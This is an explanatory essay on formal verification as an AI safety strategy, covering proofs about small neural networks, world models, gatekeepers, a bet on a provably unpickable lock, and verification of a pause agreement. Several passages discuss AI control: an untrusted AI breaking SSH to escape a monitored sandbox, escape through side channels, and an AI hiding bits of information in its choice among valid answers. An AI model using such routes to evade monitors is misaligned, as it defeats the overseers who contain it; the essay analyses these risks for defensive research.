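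Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks find the answer. A network gives each number about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it, so 50 gets about 230,000 times as much as 40. It then copies the number that gets the most attention. Because of this, a proof doesn't have to check most of the cases. For example, a network must be right about a given input if it is right about certain simpler inputs that contain at most three different numbers.

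They tried 102 ways of building a proof. These four show the pattern:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use some understanding of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more understanding | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which a network might be wrong, and an attacker needs to find only one error.

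The guarantees shrink because the networks also do many small things that nobody understands, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each step can be off by one unit in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 10. But a proof that can't rule out every error going in the same direction has to allow for 100. In these networks, the worst case for one component was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, even though they had only a single layer and large language models have dozens.

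Dougherty considers the result "approximately a negative result". In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (October 2025), Dougherty calls it the last real chance to verify neural networks before AI becomes dangerous, and concludes that proofs about leading models would require too many resources. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the same method, compact proofs, as a way to grade people's explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Grading explanations helps people understand AI, but it falls far short of certifying a chatbot.

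Omohundro largely accepts this objection. Mathematicians can put limits on what simpler networks do by calculating with ranges of numbers, but the ranges tend to grow too wide. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as separate numbers gives a range of −1 to 1. Better methods track such connections, but a network with billions of weights has far too many to track them all.

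His solution is to leave the network alone and have a gatekeeper, like the one in ARIA's original plan, check a proof that each proposed action is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro had also written in 2023 that language models looked too messy to verify. The gatekeeper is a good answer to the problem of intractable weights because nobody has to look inside the network, but it depends completely on the world model and the safety specification.

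### Describing the world in mathematics

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. He points out that in biology, scientists don't know what all human DNA does. He would rather people spent the time listing specific dangers and asking why each one would or wouldn't happen.

Andrew Dickson made a longer version of this argument in a 2024 essay. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

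Dickson also thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with such a simulation, the buyer of a DNA machine would have to know that their machine matched the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Dickson thinks the absence of such proofs from today's products suggests they are not practical, since they would be very valuable.

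Omohundro replies that he never proposed a system for working out which DNA is safe. Under Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, he explains that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. If L is the list, the specification is

made(s) → s is in L

A specification that allows only sequences on a board's approved list is short, and proving that a system meets it requires no biology. But the 2023 paper did say that AI would not synthesise biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so critics had good reason to take that claim literally. The list also blocks every new sequence until the board approves it. Hatfield-Dodds asks supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that stops dangerous work without stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist. Under the list, Esvelt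 would have to ask the board before making each new sequence.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version, arguing that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody knows the temperature. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the check would cover 30,000 pairs, each within a tiny patch of membrane, instead of simulating 36 trillion cells. Because it errs on the side of caution, the check would wrongly reject some gene therapies.

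This check is much more plausible than simulating a body, though Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard at present. But even a cautious model can leave something out. For example, influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a model of bare proteins could miss these viruses. The check also doesn't cover diseases that kill crops.

Ammann's approach works better for machinery. One design pairs an AI controller with a simple backup, and the proof has to show only that the backup could still rescue the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water tank overflows at 100 centimetres. The AI can raise the level by at most 5 centimetres a minute. The backup needs two minutes to open a drain, and the water could rise another 10 centimetres in that time. The AI can safely keep control for one more minute if the level is no higher than

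100 − 5 − 10 = 85 centimetres

Above that, the backup takes over. The proof depends on a few facts about pumps and none about how the AI thinks. If the drain is blocked, the proof no longer applies, so Ammann would add a monitor that compares the tank with the model and switches to the backup when the two differ.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but replies that they would be "entirely pointless" if people had a guarantee. He doubts that anyone can build cautious models of complicated systems that are still useful, and calls the whole programme vaporware, a product that is announced but never delivered. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and projects at ARIA and elsewhere were under way to test it. Hatfield-Dodds is right about the word "guarantee", but a backup and a monitor make a tank safer whatever the result is called.

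Dickson described supporters as promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the safety specification can allow a small probability of harm, as ε does. That makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still comes from the world model. If the model leaves out the way a disaster actually happens, its one-in-a-million figure means very little.

Attackers make such omissions much more dangerous. Omohundro answered Dickson by pointing to the world's five million bridges, which engineers build from well-tested rules that a computer could check. A commenter replied that those rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule while looking for places where the rules fall short. Omohundro says elsewhere that an attacker could make an engineer's assumptions false by tampering with the manufacture of steel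 beams, so he wants formal models to cover the weaknesses in their own assumptions too. That could take a long time. Wei Dai notes that cryptographers needed decades to define much simpler ideas about security.

An older worry is that current physics might be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. This is far-fetched for a dam but less so for a superintelligence, and Ammann excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new physics just by thinking.

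People are even harder to model than machines or viruses. Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended, and considers it unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. One commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann has a partial answer to the fear that an AI could hide messages in its work. If 1,024 answers would pass the checker, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give the answer or decline, which is one bit. However, few important questions outside mathematics have only one acceptable answer.

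Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters describe narrow, well-understood problems when asked whether the plan is feasible, and all of advanced AI when asked why it matters, though he acknowledges that the two answers often come from different people. Supporters' replies do fit that pattern. They are convincing about tanks and lists of sequences, and Ammann's suggested uses in power grids and supply chains seem reasonable too. They are much weaker on a new disease or a persuasive lie, which were the reasons for going beyond ordinary software.

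### Could verified programs compete with AI?

Even when a proof is possible, people may not use it. Hatfield-Dodds expects that ordinary programs, verified or not, will never match machine learning at the things it does best. People would use verified programs where those worked well, but they would keep using neural networks for the rest, where the danger would remain. A critic in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* thinks Omohundro's gatekeeper is almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if every potentially dangerous use of AI has to go through one. An AI that must prove the safety of each decision would lose business to one that can act without a proof.

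Ammann replies that people could build many narrow systems that together do a wide range of tasks. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work these systems would cover. That is the most important figure, but nobody in the exchange gave one. A company might accept a gatekeeper on a chemical plant, where accidents are expensive and the rules are fairly clear, but it would probably not accept one for answering emails.

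Some supporters would rather avoid AI agents altogether and build "tool AI", which answers questions but does not pursue goals. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a loop:

```
while True:
    action = ask_tool("What should the robot do next?")
    robot.do(action)
```

The tool only answers questions, while the robot acts all day. Developers could make the tool refuse questions about what to do next, but then it would not be very useful.

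Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy and says this is why the world needs gatekeepers. He also warns that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. Such models make his task harder, because a gatekeeper protects only the equipment behind it. Somebody with a phone and an unrestricted model can still reach every bank, laboratory and person that has no gatekeeper. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a law requiring powerful hardware everywhere to block any program without a safety proof. That would close the loophole if every chipmaker and country complied, which is a very demanding condition.

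### Can an AI export what it knows?

Tegmark has a different answer to the competition problem. If an AI could turn its knowledge into ordinary code, people could run the code and leave the AI switched off. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he imagines that Bengio has invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Rather than put Bengio in the cockpit, he says, people would ask him to write the method as a program and then verify the program. Cats can't write any of their knowledge as code, people can write a modest fraction of theirs, and Tegmark conjectures that the fraction keeps growing with intelligence.

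Tegmark and Omohundro had given a reason to think that replacing a trained neural network with ordinary software wouldn't reduce performance much. Neural networks learn well because training can adjust their weights a little at a time. After training, a network is just one way of carrying out a calculation, and ordinary software may do the same calculation as well or better.

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are a small example in Tegmark's favour. People worked out what the networks do, and a programmer can write the same method in a few lines of code that are always right, while the networks are right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues mention that Michaud and colleagues automated this kind of translation for some very small networks. But everyone already knew how to find the largest number, whereas Tegmark hopes to get undiscovered algorithms out of networks billions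 of times larger.

The conjecture could also be true and still not help enough, because it concerns only the fraction of its knowledge that a network can export. Suppose a network has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20%, which leaves 80 units that only the network can use. A smarter network has 1,000 units and can export 60%, which leaves 400. The fraction has tripled, as Tegmark hopes, but five times as much knowledge stays inside the network. The smarter network would have to export more than 92% to leave less behind than the first. Until that happened, companies would have a growing reason to run the network itself.

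Code exported from a neural network also needs a specification. Engineers can state where a rocket should arrive and how much fuel it may burn. But although a network that detects sarcasm might export a readable program, nobody could say precisely what a proof about that program should show.

Tegmark and Omohundro themselves also raise a problem of timing. Humans are the only species that can turn what they know into code fairly well, so an AI may have to reach human level before it can do this with most of its knowledge, and by then it may be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a second AI could examine the first one's network and write the code. That seems more promising, since a proof checker would catch the second AI's mistakes about anything in the specification.

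Success at vericoding shows that AI can write verified programs when people supply the specifications, often for tasks that programmers already understand. It doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true, which for now rests mainly on a comparison between cats and people. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a better test. Researchers could, for example, train a network to sort lists, then see whether others given only the network can recover a sorting algorithm. They could repeat this with increasingly capable networks on harder tasks and measure how much of each network's performance survives in the exported code. If that share rose towards 100%, Hatfield-Dodds would have to give up much of his objection.

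### A bet on an unpickable lock

One of these disagreements led to a bet with a deadline. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper gives "a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key" as an example of possible provable hardware, and Goldhaber and Omohundro later listed a provably unpickable mechanical lock as a suggested project. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would manage it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

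The discussion under *Provably Safe AI* records the terms of the bet between Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and has made at least three matching copies. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys and be available in advance to people trying to pick the lock. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it, perhaps in a public challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if they make a credible attempt and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity. An administrator of the forum where they made the bet agreed to settle disputes, probably by asking colleagues to vote.

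At these odds, Goldhaber would break even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might help.

The first deadline is less than four weeks away and no verified lock seems to have appeared, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. Someone did build an "unpickable" lock this year, but apparently without a proof. Vedhathiri (2026), in *The Unpickable Lock*, describes a design by the engineer Shane Wighton in which turning the key moves the whole mechanism out of a lockpicker's reach. Omohundro had recommended a similar design that separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. By early May, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026)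 had reported that Wighton's lock had been defeated.

Both sides could use Wighton's lock as evidence. Omohundro could say that a clever design failed because it had no proof, and Hatfield-Dodds could say that a proof would have covered only the attacks its author thought of. When Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds agreed on their terms, other commenters immediately asked what counts as picking. One wondered about an electronic key that probes the lock and adjusts its own shape. A Hackaday reader argued that any lock must behave slightly differently inside when the right key is inserted, and that a sensitive enough instrument could detect the difference, which would be a side channel.

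If nobody seriously tried to build a verified lock, Goldhaber's loss will be better evidence of people's priorities than of what proofs can do. Omohundro declined to bet for this reason, saying that such projects should happen, not that they would. But Hatfield-Dodds had predicted that either nobody would try or any attempt would fail, and a programme meant to secure DNA machines and drones should have been able to find someone to work on a lock.

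### What the objections leave standing

Critics have a strong case that proofs won't be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, since a persuasive chatbot or an unlisted disease could get around them. Ammann does not dispute this, and writes that guaranteed safe AI is not a general cure for AI risk. Omohundro has conceded less. He agrees that the AI itself and the society around it are harder to verify than software and chips, but according to Dougherty, he would still rather close the gap between specifications and the world than rely on several imperfect defences.

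The same arguments barely weaken the case for verifying ordinary code. An operating-system kernel doesn't contain billions of poorly understood weights. A verified compression library is an alternative to unverified ones, so it doesn't have to outperform machine learning. Dickson's distinction between symbols and the world supports the case, because whether a firewall delivered a message that nobody sent is mostly a question about symbols. Such software can still fail because of a flawed specification or a side channel, but proving something useful about it doesn't require a model of human biology.

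Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software and wants formal verification in a portfolio of safety research, but he objects to treating better software security as a plan for AI safety. He later clarified that it could be part of one. Others in the same discussion thought security and safety were more closely connected, because if a developer had an AI that was safe and powerful enough to help the world through a dangerous period, a thief could copy it and use the copy to defeat the plan.

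Dougherty has heard a similar view from a researcher in AI control, the field that tries to get useful work from AI without trusting it. The researcher said, "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", and asked Dougherty to make sure that SSH, the software administrators use to log in to distant computers, wasn't broken. A control plan might have an untrusted AI work inside a sealed system while other software monitors it. If the AI can break the login software, the rest of the plan may be worthless.

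Dougherty would go further and let the AI affect the outside world only through programs that it can prove correct. He still thinks a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could escape through a side channel. He is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that people will have some time to use those proofs.

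## Is verified software an alternative to a pause or a use for one?

Dougherty's bet depends on people having some time between when proofs become easy to produce and when an AI can get around them. A pause could lengthen that time. But Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended provable safety in 2024 partly because they thought a pause wouldn't hold, which makes it sound like a substitute for one.

### What Omohundro and Dai disagreed about

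Omohundro would prefer a pause. In a separate discussion, he ranked possible worlds by safety. In the safest, people never create AI. The next has a pause long enough to build safe infrastructure carefully. After that come a world where only a few tightly regulated government laboratories have powerful AI, and one with strict controls on AI chips and data centres. Omohundro thought it was too late for any of these, because a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model already ran on a $90 hobby computer. The remaining option was to rebuild the world's infrastructure while AI kept improving.

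In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Dai asked whether anyone understood human values well enough to formalise the rules of a society, and doubted that philosophers would make enough progress in time. Omohundro answered that AI attacks on voting, banking and communications were the more immediate danger. He suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, so that people could be confident the software carried them out correctly. Dai thought this was feasible but far too modest to replace a pause.

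Quadratic voting software could be proven to meet its specification and still be open to manipulation. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits, so 100 credits allow 10 votes. A proof could show that the software always deducts the right number of credits. But someone who splits the same 100 credits evenly among four false names gets 5 votes from each, or 20 in total, and AI makes false names much easier to create. Even a perfectly run vote also would not stop an engineered virus.

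In reply, Omohundro wrote that a pause "would be great if it were possible". He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, though he doubted it had slowed anybody down. Since he expected any pause to be short, he wanted people to spend it working out the pieces of provable safety. So for Omohundro, verified software is a good use of a pause and a fallback if there isn't one.

He also imagines a later world in which provable data centres and factories put absolute limits on computing power and on AI's ability to improve itself. Those limits would do much of what a pause does, but they would require hardware that nobody has built. Dai was right about anything people could build soon.

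### What a short pause could buy

Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two sides would both gain by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Suppose, with invented scores, that two developers get 3 points each if both pause and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

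One commenter told Goldhaber and Omohundro that a pause doesn't have to be stable to help. If the United States stopped and China didn't, fewer people would be working on dangerous AI, and everyone else would have more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

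Goldhaber and Omohundro objected to a pause by the United States alone, which few supporters of a pause want. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this mismatch with a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

A six-month pause would be useful for some kinds of verification. Zellic's proof about an x86 program, for example, took about six weeks. A utility that needs three and a half years to replace its controllers would gain much less, unless it was going to miss the deadline by only a few months. A pause would also delay the better AI models that could write proofs. It therefore helps most with work that existing models can do, or that has to wait for people and equipment.

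Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could progress, would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. He thinks a pause could plausibly be 10 times as useful once AI can help solve the problems the pause is meant to address. One reply to him was that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make later ones easier to arrange. Scher and colleagues worry that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. If developers train a dangerous model before the pause begins, governments will have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

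The need for better verification tools is now a weaker reason to delay a pause. AI can already prove useful properties of libraries and messaging apps, so people would have capable tools even if a pause started tomorrow.

Many supporters of a pause plan to use the time for something other than verified software. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of the pro-halt book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" and says that it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will behave well. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their proposed halt that include years of success in the alignment field and strong controls on misuse. They accept that people may eventually be able to harden all critical software, but expect AI to become able to attack it before that work is finished. They also expect AI to make some weapons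 that are too hard to defend against.

### Checking a pause agreement

Countries are more likely to keep an agreement if they expect to catch cheats. Suppose that a developer who cheats gets 4 points if nobody notices, but only 1 if the other side finds out and starts racing too. If d is the chance of detection, honesty pays when

4(1 − d) + d < 3

which means that d has to be more than a third. If secretly winning the race were worth 10 points, d would have to be more than 78%. So the more valuable people expect superintelligence to be, the better the checks need to be.

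The AI company employees' open letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), says the world does not yet have the tools for such checks. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers trying to build them. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two countries could and couldn't check together.

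Omohundro gave up on a pause because he thought it would be unstable, but his plan could help with that problem. He expects provably protected hardware to let people put "hard controls" on the computing power an AI can use and on its ability to copy itself. If each country could trust such controls in the other's data centres, a pause would be much more stable.

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed less ambitious methods at a workshop in May. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), covers several ways for a data centre to show outsiders what it is doing without giving them its model weights:

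| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip signs a report on the software it is running | The owner may tamper with the chip, and everyone has to trust its manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The operator proves that a certain model gave a certain answer, without revealing the model | The proof has usually taken far more computing than the answer |
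| Recomputation | An inspector reruns a sample of the logged work and compares the results | Honest results can differ, and the log may be incomplete |
| Power sensors | A device estimates from the chips' electricity use what kind of work they are doing | The readings are noisy and give only a rough picture |

Results can differ even when nobody cheats, because computers round their arithmetic. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

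Formal verification would support all of these methods. Adam Chlipala of MIT told the workshop how proofs that take less work could help remove flaws from software and hardware. A flaw in the program that signs a chip's reports can let the chip's owner send false ones. Proofs could also show that a monitoring device sends out only what the agreement allows. Without that assurance, a government would have good reason to suspect that the device was being used to steal model weights.

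Even a flawless monitor covers only the chips it knows about. Its specification might say, for every chip c:

(registered(c) and training(c)) → reported(c)

A country could obey this rule on every registered chip and still train a model on chips it had hidden. Inspectors would have to find those chips by other means, such as sales records, electricity use and informants.

The workshop summary warns that reports from hardware inside an adversary's data centre probably won't be enough if the adversary is a government. It adds that outside measurements may be harder to fake. Researchers have made the most progress on proving which model is running. A pause agreement would depend on proving how much computing went into training a model, which is still largely future work.

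Scher and colleagues' agreement, for example, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in training.) Inspectors would have physical access to large data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

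If each of those 16 chips does 500 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 125 million seconds

or about four years. That sounds safe, but training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years it would be 1/27 of what it was, and the 16 chips could do the same job in under two months.

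The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban is much harder to check, because someone can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Checks can't stop a country that openly expels the inspectors, so the agreement would need to be backed by sanctions or stronger measures.

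Arms-control negotiators have dealt with similar problems. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete ban on nuclear tests could be summed up by one number, how many inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement could likewise ban huge training runs and leave out research, but continued research would make the ban less effective every year.

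### Could the promise of proofs weaken support for a pause?

Support for slowing AI is currently broad. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. If people came to believe that proofs would soon protect the power grid and the banks, some might decide that racing was safe.

This argument has no direct evidence behind it, since nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about verified software changes people's views on a pause. Omohundro supported both verified software and a pause. But Scher and colleagues chose to answer people who ask why the world can't just build defences and adapt, so at least some people reason this way.

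A small effect could matter a lot. Take the earlier invented figures, with a 20% chance of fast progress without a pause and, in that case, a 10% chance of a catastrophe through software, which verification would cut to 7.5%. Now add a 10% chance of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that verification wouldn't affect. The total risk falls from

0.20 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 4%

to

0.20 × (0.075 + 0.10) = 3.5%

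If the promise of verification also raised the chance of fast, unpaused progress from 20% to about 23%, the total would return to 4%, cancelling the benefit.

Some philosophers make a more general version of this argument using the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps the climber get higher before falling, so it makes the fall worse. The analogy shows how a real safety improvement could backfire, but it is too pessimistic for verified software, which might prevent some catastrophes.

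Verified monitoring could also lower the total risk by making a pause easier to agree on. If it reduced the chance of fast, unpaused progress from 20% to 17.5%, the total risk would fall to 3.5%, even if no one hardened any power stations. People who promote verified software could therefore do a lot of good by working on monitoring for a pause and by being clear that proofs about software don't make racing safe.

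### What to fund first

Funders don't yet know whether there will be a pause or how fast AI will improve, so the safest early investments are projects that take a long time and would be useful either way.

Critics disagreed with Goldhaber and Omohundro about how much AI could speed up the work. One thought that even with powerful AI, the full plan would need a Manhattan Project lasting at least 5 to 10 years. He accepted that AI could do most of the technical work, but worried about changing programmers' habits and replacing physical equipment. Omohundro replied that programmers would only have to ask AI for proofs.

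Proof tools need exact rules for what code in each programming language does. If a program adds 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer, Java gives −2,147,483,648 and Python gives 2,147,483,648. In C, the language standard allows anything to happen. A proof that relies on the wrong rule may not apply to the real program. Writing these rules is slow and needs expert judgement, but one good set works for every program in the language, so it is worth funding early.

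Training people takes time too. Supporters of formal methods have suggested that charities fund an international fellowship, a summer school for researchers, and a two- or three-month online course for working programmers. They want to teach in many countries because hospitals and banks everywhere need protection. They also propose lending small teams of verification engineers to companies and cities, building libraries of reusable specifications, and running hardening competitions that AI companies would want to win.

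The same supporters want to pay people to find soundness bugs in proof tools. One of them recently used an AI model to search several popular tools and reports finding confirmed bugs in Rocq, Verus, Kani and Z3, but none in ACL2. These results make bounties look like good value, because a single bug can undermine many proofs.

They advise against simply paying a few companies to have AI produce verified replacements for popular software, because an AI system working alone would lack information about the old programs' undocumented requirements. That gap is a good reason to hold off on full correctness proofs for old programs, but it matters much less for proofs that a program never crashes.

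Experts have been less enthusiastic about one related kind of verification. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate some of 105 research areas from 1 to 5. Importance meant how far solving the area's problems would reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Multiplying the two gave a score for promise, and 76 areas received enough ratings to rank:

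| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 | 34 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 49 |
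| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |

These ratings are weak evidence against the funding proposals. They concern proofs about AI systems, which are much harder than proofs about kernels or firewalls, and the survey didn't ask about verifying power-grid software. Only 11 people rated formal verification, and just three or four rated the top area. The experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area.

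The answers also date from December 2024 to March 2025, before AI had proved much about real software. If formal verification's tractability score rose from 3.09 to 4 and nothing else changed, its promise score would be about 15.3, which would move it from 54th to around 27th. It would still rank well below research on testing models for dangerous abilities, so a funder who cares about AI risk in general shouldn't spend everything on proofs.

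O'Brien and colleagues do agree with the supporters of formal methods about training. The survey report recommends programmes to develop talent, and larger, coordinated projects on security problems that need more than $10 million. Several of those problems, including confidential computing, matter for protecting model weights as well as for checking compliance with a pause.

Funding should go first to people, language rules, specifications for systems that rarely change, equipment that can accept verified software later, and monitoring for a possible agreement. Full proofs of large, old programs can mostly wait for better AI. But if governments agree to a pause, funders should stop waiting, because a better model might not arrive for years.
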